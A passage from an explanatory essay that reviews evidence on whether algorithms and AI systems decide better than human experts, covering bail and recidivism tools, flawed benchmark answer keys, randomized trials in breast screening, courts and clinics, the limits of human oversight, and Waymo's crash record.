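In the last row, the algorithm chooses 100 people to jail from the 850 whom the lenient judges released, so every outcome is known. If 50 of those 100 had failed to return, 80 failures remain. The strict judges also jailed 100 more people than the lenient ones, but prevented only 25 failures, which left 105. Because the defendants are alike and the number released is now the same, the difference between 105 and 80 comes from how the strict judges and the algorithm chose the extra 100 people to jail.

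On the real data, the algorithm clearly did better in this kind of test. However, the lenient judges made the first selection using everything they saw in the courtroom, so the test compares a strict judge with a lenient judge plus an algorithm. The researchers must also assume that strict and lenient judges interpret what they see in the courtroom equally well.

The study's headline figures also required the algorithm to rank the whole caseload afresh, including defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed. The team simulated outcomes for those defendants under various assumptions about what the judges might have known. Compared with the judges, the algorithm could cut crime, measured mainly by failure to appear, by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail. Alternatively, it could cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more crime. Either way, it could also reduce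 racial disparities. These are upper figures that assume everyone obeys the algorithm, and no court has achieved them.

The study also found that the judges' release rate fell at first as predicted risk rose, then levelled off. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges released defendants with a 75% risk nearly as often as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from all levels of risk, rather than only the next most dangerous. Much of the judges' error came from the weight they gave to the current charge, the bias described in the previous section. A model that the team trained to imitate the judges' decisions, rather than to predict outcomes, reduced crime more than the judges did, just as Dawes's models of students had predicted grades better than the students.

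### Mistakes or different aims

A judge who releases a risky defendant may have judged the risk correctly but cared about something else, such as keeping a young person in work. A comparison that measures only risk can count that release as a mistake, an error that Ludwig and Mullainathan call "omitted payoff bias". To address this, the bail team checked other things that a judge might plausibly care about, including rearrest, violence and racial disparity. The algorithm did better on those too, though no one can check every aim a judge could have.

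In 2024, the economist Ashesh Rambachan published a method that tests whether any consistent aim, combined with any private information, could explain a judge's decisions if the judge's predictions were accurate, so researchers don't have to list possible aims. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied it to the 25 judges who had heard the most cases, at least 5,000 each.

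A judge who predicts accurately will jail defendants whose risk is above some level. That level may depend on age, for instance, if the judge is gentler with the young. Among defendants of the same age, everyone the judge releases should then be below the level and everyone the judge jails above it. So if we divide these defendants into bands by the risk that their files suggest, the people released in one band should never fail to return more often than the people jailed in another band would have if released.

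Nobody can observe how many of the jailed people would have failed to return, but other judges' decisions set an upper limit. In another invented example, lenient judges release 90 of a band of 100 similar defendants, and 18 of those released fail to return. Even if all 10 who stayed in jail would also have failed, the total for the band is at most 28. The judge under test releases 70 from an equivalent 100, and 14 of those fail. At most 14 of the 30 whom this judge jailed, or 47%, would therefore have failed. If the people this judge released from a band with riskier files failed 55% of the time, the judge was freeing people who were worse risks than some of those in jail. No single cut-off can account for that, whatever the judge saw in court.

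Rambachan and Ludwig found such contradictions for at least five of the 25 judges (20%), who reacted too little to differences in risk between defendants. The other judges may also have predicted poorly, because the test detects only mistakes that no private information could excuse. It can also wrongly flag judges who care about something the data omit. For example, a defendant with small children might be more likely to miss a hearing, but a judge might also find it harder to justify jailing them. Rambachan and Ludwig reran the test assuming that judges' aims depended on nothing in the file, on race, on race and age, and on race and the seriousness of the charge, and the conclusion held.

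In their simulations, a statistical rule did at least as well as the judges who made systematic mistakes, under a range of views about how bad detention is compared with a missed hearing. Whether the rule does better when it replaces every decision depends on which of those views one holds, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary of Rambachan's results. This case for the algorithm is more limited than the 24.7% suggests, but better supported. It also concerns New York's bail system as it was before the law changed in 2019.

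Doctors who decide whom to test for a heart attack create the same gap in the data, since untested patients have no test results. In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), Mullainathan and the physician Ziad Obermeyer trained a model to predict patients' risk and looked at what happened to patients after they left the emergency department. Doctors tested many patients whom the model rated low-risk and who gained nothing from the test. They also sent home many it rated high-risk without testing them, and some of those patients went on to have serious heart trouble or die. Some shifts test more readily than others, and the researchers used that variation much as the bail study had used lenient judges, with the same result. Financial incentives might explain too many tests or too few, but can't easily explain both. The doctors seem to have relied on too simple a picture of risk and given too much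 weight to obvious signs such as chest pain.

### COMPAS, online volunteers and simple models

Unlike the bail algorithm, which was a research tool, the commercial predictor of reoffending COMPAS has informed decisions about more than a million defendants, according to *Psychological AI*. It uses over 130 variables that its maker does not disclose. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested it in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018). They gave people recruited online short descriptions of real defendants and asked whether each would offend again within two years. The pooled answers were right about 67% of the time and COMPAS about 65%. A regression that used only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS. Dressel and Farid concluded that their results cast serious doubt on the whole effort to predict reoffending by algorithm.

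Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues replied in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (2020). Dressel and Farid had told their volunteers after each answer whether it was right, but judges almost never get feedback so quickly. Without that feedback, people did considerably worse. The volunteers also saw only a few tidy, relevant facts, whereas a judge has to deal with police reports, victims' statements and the defendant's manner, so even good volunteers are a poor substitute for a court.

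The reply refutes the idea that untrained people predict as well as statistical models. It leaves intact Dressel and Farid's other 2018 finding, that COMPAS, with its 130 variables, did no better than a regression on two facts. That finding compares two algorithms, so it is a reason to distrust an expensive, secret product but not to prefer unaided judges.

Simple models have done nearly as well as complex ones elsewhere. In the Fragile Families challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams used nearly 13,000 variables on more than 4,000 families to predict how the lives of children in a long-running American study had turned out by age 15. The best entries explained about 20% of the variation in school grades and in material hardship, and about 5% for outcomes such as eviction. The organisers' four-variable baseline model was only slightly worse. No human forecasters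 competed, so the results don't show whether social workers would have done better or worse, but they suggest that some outcomes are hard to predict even from a very long file.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi offer an explanation for the court results. Machine learning gains most from rich material such as images, sound and text, while a criminal risk file contains a handful of facts such as age, previous offences and employment. This is plausible for bail, but it can't be the complete explanation, because the Fragile Families teams had plenty of variables and gained little from them.

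### Where the evidence on judges stands

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the comparisons are difficult and the results mixed. They report that the tools have some predictive power. The usual measure is the AUC, which is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a random person who goes on to fail than to a random person who does not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. In one review of six pretrial tools, the values ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. Plain accuracy is less informative, because if under 5% of people reoffend, a tool that always predicts no reoffending is right more than 95% of the time.

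The answer also depends on the tool. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) used data from a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment to compare its recommendations with the decisions of judges who decided alone. The recommendations were wrong more often than the judges, mostly because they were too harsh, calling for cash bail for more people who would not have reoffended. In a commentary on that work, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) treats selective labels as a general obstacle to testing new AI systems in fields where people currently trust only humans to decide.

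Whether an algorithm decides better than a judge also depends on the judge. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that about 10% of judges did better than a risk algorithm when they overruled it, on both accuracy and fairness. These judges were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked and less likely to overreact to striking events. The sample was 62 judges, so only about six were in this group, too few to say much about what makes a judge good at this. Still, the result suggests that an algorithm can do better than the average judge but worse than the best ones, and a defendant who appears before one of the best would be worse off with the algorithm.

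A Texas study shows what kind of information the files omit. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County. Short decision trees could reproduce most of the rulings, but between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's rulings did not fit any good tree. The team read the hearing records for a sample of these and traced every one to clerical errors, charges in other counties, or details that came up at the hearing and never reached the database. Some of the apparent inconsistency therefore reflected what the magistrates knew, and a rule built on the database would have got the facts wrong in those cases.

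Manchanda and colleagues found that, on similar cases, each magistrate ruled the same way 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. Two of them disagreed in 94% of the cases where the defendant was 24 or younger. The researchers had no data on how the defendants later behaved, so they could not say which magistrate was right.

### When the recorded answer is the wrong one

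All these comparisons rely on the recorded outcome. A system can predict that outcome very well and still make bad decisions if it is a poor substitute for what people care about. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard example. American health systems used a commercial score to decide which patients should get extra care. The score predicted each patient's future medical costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who got extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

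The score was a good predictor of cost, and someone who compared it with doctors' forecasts of cost might well have found it more accurate. In criminal justice, rearrest is a similarly imperfect stand-in for crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in studies that use failure to appear in court, which the court itself records. This is one reason the New York bail results are more credible than the results on reoffending.

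In other fields, the "right answer" is a human expert's judgment. Researchers testing a system on old scans, for instance, may have no biopsy for most of them and rely on a panel of radiologists instead. The comparison then can't show that the system is more accurate than the panel. If the panel is right about 95% of scans, a system that is always right will score 95%, and one that always agrees with the panel, mistakes included, will score 100%. As the system improves, a larger share of its apparent errors are really the panel's.

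Physics tests for language models show how large the effect can be. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to recheck six widely used sets of questions. In the three sets that drew on published exercises, they examined 152 cases where every attempt by a leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been marked wrong. The fault lay with the question, the reference answer or the marking software in 148 cases, and with the model in 4. One program gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the key gave the equivalent √6*P*/18.

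The model's published score on CritPt, a harder set written by experts, was 32%. When physicists worked out their own answers to 56 of the 70 problems, without changing the questions, and marked the model against those answers, it scored 83%. Some of the other corrected scores come from smaller sets, because the auditors threw out flawed questions. Where they rechecked only the answers marked wrong, they would also have missed wrong answers that had been marked right. The corrected scores may therefore be somewhat too high, but not by enough to make the original scores accurate.

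Better answer keys don't remove the difficulty. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations, with answers, from specialists. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. But an automated check after the final runs found two questions that left a convention unspecified, so an agent could reach a different answer without making a mistake. The team's key accepts the conventions that the agents chose, and the team warns that other ambiguities may remain. The comparison with humans is also weak, because no second group of physicists took the test. Chandra and colleagues estimate only that a leading expert would need about a day or less for a typical problem, and they do not estimate how often that expert would get it wrong.

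## Randomised trials and field experiments

Past cases can show how well a rule would have done if everyone had obeyed it. In practice, a judge may ignore a risk score, and a radiologist may look less carefully at a scan if the software has marked nothing on it. A randomised trial includes these reactions because its staff are free to use or ignore the system's help. But the result holds only for the staff, cases and software in the trial, and the software is often out of date by the time the results appear.

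### Breast screening in Sweden

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or to AI-supported screening. The software sorted scans for reading by one radiologist or two, and marked suspicious areas.

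Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.031). The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between two rounds of screening or within two years of the last one. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so the AI group had more cancers detected without a higher rate of false alarms. Interim results had also shown a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload with AI, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

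Interval cancers are the best check on whether screening missed something dangerous. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This 12% reduction was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to test whether AI raised the rate by more than 20%, and the data narrowly ruled that out. So the trial gives good evidence that radiologists with AI can do much less reading without missing more cancers, but only weak evidence that they miss fewer.

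The published rates also imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a difference of 1.4, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and finding them early may have helped. Others might never have made the woman ill, so she had unnecessary treatment. Two years of follow-up is too short to show how many cancers were of each kind.

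At least one radiologist read every scan in the trial, so it tested radiologists working with AI rather than AI alone. The evidence on AI alone comes from past scans. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test on 115,973 cases. AI found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women and the first human reader found 7.54, but AI would have called back 6.5% of the women for more tests, compared with the reader's 5.5%. That is between four and five extra false alarms for each extra cancer found, so which of them did better depends on how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer.

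### A risk score in a Wisconsin court

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, and finds that the Public Safety Assessment was harsher than judges. At a first hearing there, the judge either releases a defendant on a signed promise or demands cash bail. The assessment rates the defendant's risk from age and criminal history, and a fixed formula turns the ratings into a recommendation. The trial randomised whether the judge saw the assessment in 1,891 cases.

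Nobody can count the judge's errors directly because of selective labels, so the team estimated only the difference in errors between defendants the judge saw with the score and those the judge saw without it.

| | Released | Released and misbehave | Released and behave | Needless bail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 700 | 140 | 560 | *N* − 560 |
| Judge with score | 680 | 120 | 560 | *N* − 560 |

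*N* is the unknown number of defendants in each group who would behave if released. Random assignment makes it the same for both groups, apart from chance variation, so it cancels when one row is subtracted from the other. Here the score prevents 20 bad releases and causes no extra needless bail. The method also requires that the score affect defendants only through the judge's decision. That would not hold if, say, the judge told them about the score.

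In the real data, the score did not detectably change the judge's accuracy. The judge agreed with the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but demanded cash bail in about a quarter of cases with or without the score. Because the same judge handled both kinds of case, the judge may have learned from the score what to look for and applied this in cases without it, which would hide some of the score's value.

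No defendant faced the score alone, so the team could only put bounds on how it would have performed. As in New York, the difficulty is the defendants whom the score would have released but the judge did not, about 9% of the cases the judge decided alone. Across all the cases the judge decided alone, the score would have led to cash bail in about 36%, against the judge's 25%. Even on the assumptions most favourable to the score, it would have imposed clearly more needless bail than the judge, without clearly preventing enough additional misconduct to make up for it.

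The team also calculated how the result depends on the weight given to each kind of error. If the outcome is a missed court date, the data favour the judge when one needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed date. If it is a new violent crime, they favour the judge when the ratio is at least 0.35. Below those ratios the data are inconclusive, and they do not favour the score at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

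Llama 3, a 2024 language model, did no better when the team gave it the facts that go into the score, and it too was harsher than the judge. These interim results cover about 40% of the trial's cases, in one county. The score is also a much cruder tool than the algorithm that beat New York's judges on past cases, so the two findings are compatible. Still, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reach a similar conclusion from research on other court tools, that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

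### Language models against lawyers

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an invented war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's ruling followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy did not. The reverse was true of the judges, while law students had behaved like the model. Posner and Saran tried rewording the instructions to make the model decide more like a judge, without success.

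The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports an April 2026 lecture in which Eric Posner described another experiment. Judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law governed a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent answers and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rule consistently and made no mistakes. Posner suggested that this might be a weakness as well as a strength, because law students also apply rules rigidly and few people would want them as judges. His point is fair where the law leaves room for mercy, but it does not excuse the judges' factual errors.

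Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the legal rule against the justice of the case. The models largely ignored justice if told to follow the law, and ignored the law if told to be just. The models' decisions on the same case also varied much less than people's. If a court used such a model, whoever wrote its instructions would decide for all cases how to balance law and justice, which judges now do case by case.

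The order of the evidence in criminal cases can sway even experienced judges. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) found in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* that such procedural details, which ought to be irrelevant, also influenced OpenAI's models. The effect was weaker in the newer GPT-5.2, but changing the instructions did not reliably remove it.

Some legal work has no single right answer, so experts have to judge its quality. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, by Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), sixteen American professors of contract law wrote answers to 40 typical student questions. They then compared 2,918 anonymous pairs of answers, choosing the one in each that they would rather give a student. They chose a language model's answer over a colleague's about 75% of the time, and all sixteen preferred the models overall. They flagged 3.5% of the models' answers as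 likely to mislead a student or hinder learning, compared with 12.1% of the professors'.

The professors varied widely. Some almost never gave a harmful answer, while one did so about 40% of the time. The models were about level with the best professors. Longer answers tended to win, but length and style together explained only part of the models' lead. The two models in the human comparison date from 2025. A later ranking, judged by another language model, also put all the newer models ahead of the professors. The professors marked short answers to first-year questions, which is very different from advising a client with money at stake.

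According to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, a trial in Pakistan covered 1,559 judges in 118 courts, about half of the country's trial judges. Some got training and JudgeGPT, a tool that finds relevant passages in Pakistani statutes and rulings and drafts an answer with citations. The others got a general training course. Judges with JudgeGPT resolved more cases. Speed matters in Pakistan, which had 2.26 million cases pending at the end of 2024, but the number of cases resolved does not show whether the rulings were right.

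### Clinical assistants in working clinics

In many African clinics, health workers with three-year diplomas do work that doctors do elsewhere, and a language model could give them the second opinion they lack. Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics around Nairobi, built a model called AI Consult into its patient records. It reads the clinician's notes during a visit and raises a red alert if something looks wrong or harmful. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how the company developed it. *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds* (Muriuki, 2025) reports that in a study of about 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

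In a later trial of patient outcomes, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the uncertainty ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without it. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues think any benefit is probably modest. Treatment failed for only about one patient in fifty, which also makes a benefit hard to detect.

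The tool did improve the paperwork, in that experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis, treatment plan and set of notes in the AI group. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study of 660 visits to two clinics in Nigeria. The 21 health workers drafted a care plan for each patient, got comments from a language model and revised the plan. A doctor then saw and treated the same patient, and afterwards rated both versions. The doctor was not supposed to know which version was which, but because of a labelling error only 491 of the ratings were properly blind.

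The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. Academic doctors who read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. With AI advice, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative but more negative tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and they did not find significantly more illness. Someone reading the notes later can see whether a plan follows from them, but not whether the health worker missed something about the patient. Studies that rely on such readers alone may overstate how much an assistant helps patients.

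### Whether a person repairs the machine's errors

Most of these arrangements assume that a person working with a machine will catch its mistakes. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis pooling many experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) reported that, on average, people do better with AI than alone, but the pair does worse than the better of the two would alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update by the same team, has far more data. Across 1,955 results, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, which puts the average assisted person ahead of about 70% of unassisted ones. In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, the pair did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two, compared with 0.23 in the 2024 meta-analysis.

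Results vary widely between studies, so the average is a poor guide to any particular task. The comparison also slightly understates how well the pair does relative to the better of the two alone. Researchers identify the better one only after measuring both, and choosing the higher of two imprecise measurements tends to overstate its performance.

A little algebra shows why a reviewer can make a good system worse. Suppose a system makes yes-or-no decisions and gets a fraction *e* of them wrong. A reviewer overturns a fraction *h* of the wrong decisions and a fraction *f* of the right ones. After the review, the error rate is

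*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term is the system's errors the reviewer missed, and the second is the errors the reviewer introduced. Review reduces errors only if *h*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. A reviewer who cannot tell which decisions are wrong overturns right and wrong ones at the same rate, so *h*/*f* is 1, and review increases errors whenever the system is right more than half the time.

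The table applies this to a fairly good reviewer, who overturns 60% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones, so *h*/*f* is 6.

| System's error rate | Error rate after review | *h*/*f* needed for review to help |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 19% | more than 2.3 |
| 10% | 13% | more than 9 |
| 5% | 11.5% | more than 19 |
| 1% | 10.3% | more than 99 |

The same reviewer who reduces the errors of a mediocre system will more than double those of a good one. The better the system, the better the reviewer has to be at spotting its mistakes. This may partly explain why the gap in the meta-analyses grew as AI improved, though the two sets of studies also differ in other ways.

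The clinics provide evidence on how well reviewers choose which advice to follow. In Nigeria, the model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and these were about as likely to move testing and prescribing away from the doctor's choices as towards them. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful ones. In the Kenyan trial, an expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts and found the clinician's decision to follow or ignore the advice justified in only 28.4% of cases. The panel also rated 918 of the 1,000 pieces of advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, so at least 634 of the 716 unjustified decisions concerned advice it considered sound. The usual mistake was to follow such advice only partly or not at all.

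Clinicians there had also made the opposite mistake of accepting harmful advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reports harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 records from 2024, and 67 of these (58%) reached the clinician's final notes. In 62% of all visits, clinicians changed nothing after seeing the tool's output. They therefore accepted harmful advice more often than their overall rate of acting on advice would suggest.

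In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), seeing an AI's predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, while extra information about the patient's context did. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, but also treated it as independent of what they had seen for themselves. Suppose, with invented figures, that a disease has odds of 1 to 9 before anyone looks at the scan, and that a shadow on the scan raises the odds sixfold, to 6 to 9, or a 40% chance. If the AI reports the same sixfold increase because of the same shadow, the odds should stay at 6 to 9. A doctor who counts the AI's report as a second piece of evidence multiplies by six again and gets 36 to 9, or 80%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless doctors can learn to avoid these mistakes,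 it is usually best to send each case either to a doctor or to the AI, and rarely to a doctor with AI advice.

People can also protect others from a model's arbitrariness by paying little attention to its output. Models with similar overall accuracy often disagree about individuals. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, 2026) tested whether such disagreement affects real decisions. At a selective American university, they trained two models to predict admission from past data and showed admissions officers the score from one of them, picked at random, for each of 19,545 applications. The two models gave 73% of the applicants different scores on a ten-point scale. Neither model was known to be worse, so the researchers did not knowingly put anyone at a disadvantage.

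For these applicants, seeing the higher of the two scores raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). But only about 4% of them were admitted, and the margin of error extends to about one percentage point, so the true effect could be as large as a quarter of an applicant's chance of admission. The experiment also does not show that the officers decided well, because there is no agreed right answer about whom to admit. They may have largely ignored the useful part of the score along with the arbitrary part.

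Laws rely heavily on human review of algorithmic decisions. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world that prescribe it, and found almost no evidence that people can review algorithms reliably. Automation bias leads people to make errors of omission, where they fail to act because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, where they follow its wrong advice against the evidence in front of them. Training and explicit instructions to check do not remove this bias. Police in London thought that matches from a live facial recognition system were correct about three times as often as they were. Judges tend to make the opposite error, often overriding recommendations to release a defendant.

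Green also objects that a human reviewer makes a poor system look safe and then takes the blame for it. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS at sentencing provided they kept their own discretion, and upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed it anyway. Green points out that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, the judge's discretion is not enough of a safeguard. Responsibility also moves from the officials who chose the system to front-line staff with little power over it, and doctors who overrule an AI may face more blame if they are wrong.

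The evidence is more mixed than Green concludes. Lee and colleagues cite studies of a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. The staff were less likely to follow the score when it was mistaken, and their decisions had a racial gap of 9%, against 20% for the algorithm alone. But in a laboratory study by Sele and Chugunova, which they also cite, people were less likely to correct a machine's least accurate recommendations. The hotline staff could probably recognise the score's errors because they knew things about the case that it did not include. Radiologists looking at the same image as the software have much less extra information to check it against.

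Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that its form of human oversight works, and get public approval before it starts. The Swedish trial is close to the evidence this would require. It tested one specific arrangement, in which the software decided how many radiologists looked at each scan, and which did not rely on a single person to notice when the software had wrongly marked a scan as suspicious.

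## Driverless taxis: the road record of a deployed system

In most of the trials above, a person made the final decision. Waymo's taxis have nobody at the wheel, although remote staff can advise them. By June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. Over the whole distance, that is about 182 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,023, or 82% fewer. There were 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, roughly 3 instead of 58. Luck can't explain a gap that large, even with so few crashes. A count of 3 could plausibly arise by chance if the expected number were as high as about 9, which is still about 85% below the human figure.

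### Building the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where the taxis run. They keep only the data for passenger vehicles on the kinds of road the taxis use, leaving out freeways, and then make several adjustments.

The researchers assume that 100 injury crashes happened for every 68 on record, based on NHTSA's estimate that 32% are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and Waymo's reduction would be 74%. The correction is a national estimate and may not fit each city. Waymo makes no such correction for serious-injury or airbag crashes, which probably makes those comparisons slightly unfavorable to its own cars.

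Crash rates also vary within a city, so the researchers weight the human rate towards the districts where the taxis drive most. Driving late at night is more dangerous, but they can't adjust for time of day because the mileage estimates are annual averages.

The benchmark counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A Waymo that covers 100 miles and then collides with another car has the same crash rate as each of them. Comparing its one crash per 100 miles with the humans' one per 200 would make it look twice as dangerous. The average police-reported crash in the United States involves 1.8 vehicles, so this mistake makes a large difference.

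The data on Waymo's crashes come from reports that NHTSA requires of every driverless operator, covering any contact that allegedly caused damage or injury. The comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, even if it allegedly contributed, because police records also leave out human-driven cars that weren't touched. This treats both groups alike, but neither count includes a car whose odd stop makes two others collide.

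Waymo's researchers published the method in peer-reviewed journals. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the first 56.7 million miles and found no type of crash in which Waymo did significantly worse than human drivers. Anyone can download the crash reports and repeat the calculation, but the mileage figures come from Waymo.

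### Where the reduction comes from

The reduction is very uneven. The table gives Waymo's figures for injury crashes over the 271.3 million miles.

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
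| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Intersection crashes make up almost half of the injury crashes avoided. Front-to-rear crashes are about a sixth of the human total but nearly half of Waymo's. The figures include every crash regardless of fault, and a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

There is some evidence that driverless cars in rear-end crashes are usually the ones hit from behind. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, analysed federal crash reports from all driverless operators between 2021 and 2024, most of them from Waymo. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit it from behind. For human drivers as a whole the two numbers are equal, since every such crash has one vehicle that hits and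 one that is hit.

A car that brakes abruptly will also be rear-ended more often. Jang checked whether driverless cars were unusually likely to be standing still when hit, and they were not (52% of cases, against 65% for human-driven cars). But a car hit while braking hard is still moving, so this check can't rule out abrupt braking. The companies write the crash descriptions themselves. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car was the striking vehicle, but a language model that read the descriptions reached that conclusion in only 7 of them. Jang therefore relied on the points of contact.

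Waymo's advantage also differs by city, from 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco to 65% fewer in Los Angeles. Most of this variation comes from the human benchmark, which is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's own rates are similar, at 0.67 and 0.86.

### Objections and Waymo's replies

Critics object that much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners, and that the cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance, as Quartz reports. The best response to the first objection is a study by the road-safety institute IIHS, which, according to Jang, found that driverless Waymos had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years. That reduction is smaller than Waymo's 82%, but it covers a different and broader set of crashes, many with no injury. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with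 Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. The figure was 90% when the comparison was with cars from 2018 to 2021, so the newness of Waymo's vehicles explains little of the difference.

The objection about routes is harder to answer, because weighting by district corrects for where the taxis drive but not for when. Waymo suspends service in some storms and emergencies, while the human benchmark includes people who drove through them. The published statistics don't show how much this affects the comparison. The average also pools every version of the software, so it can reveal little about a fault introduced in the latest one.

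Empty cars also complicate the comparison of injuries, because a driverless taxi on its way to a customer has no one inside to hurt. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. In Jang's comparison, 28% of driverless crashes injured someone, against 66% of crashes with human drivers. Counting only taxis with a passenger raises the driverless figure to 44%, which removes about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes are also down by 82%.

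That is a good answer about how often bad crashes happen, but a traveller may care more about injuries per trip. Suppose Waymo's cars drive 40% of their miles without passengers (an invented figure). Carrying passengers for a million miles would then take about 1.67 million miles of driving and produce 1.1 injury crashes, which is still 70% below the human rate.

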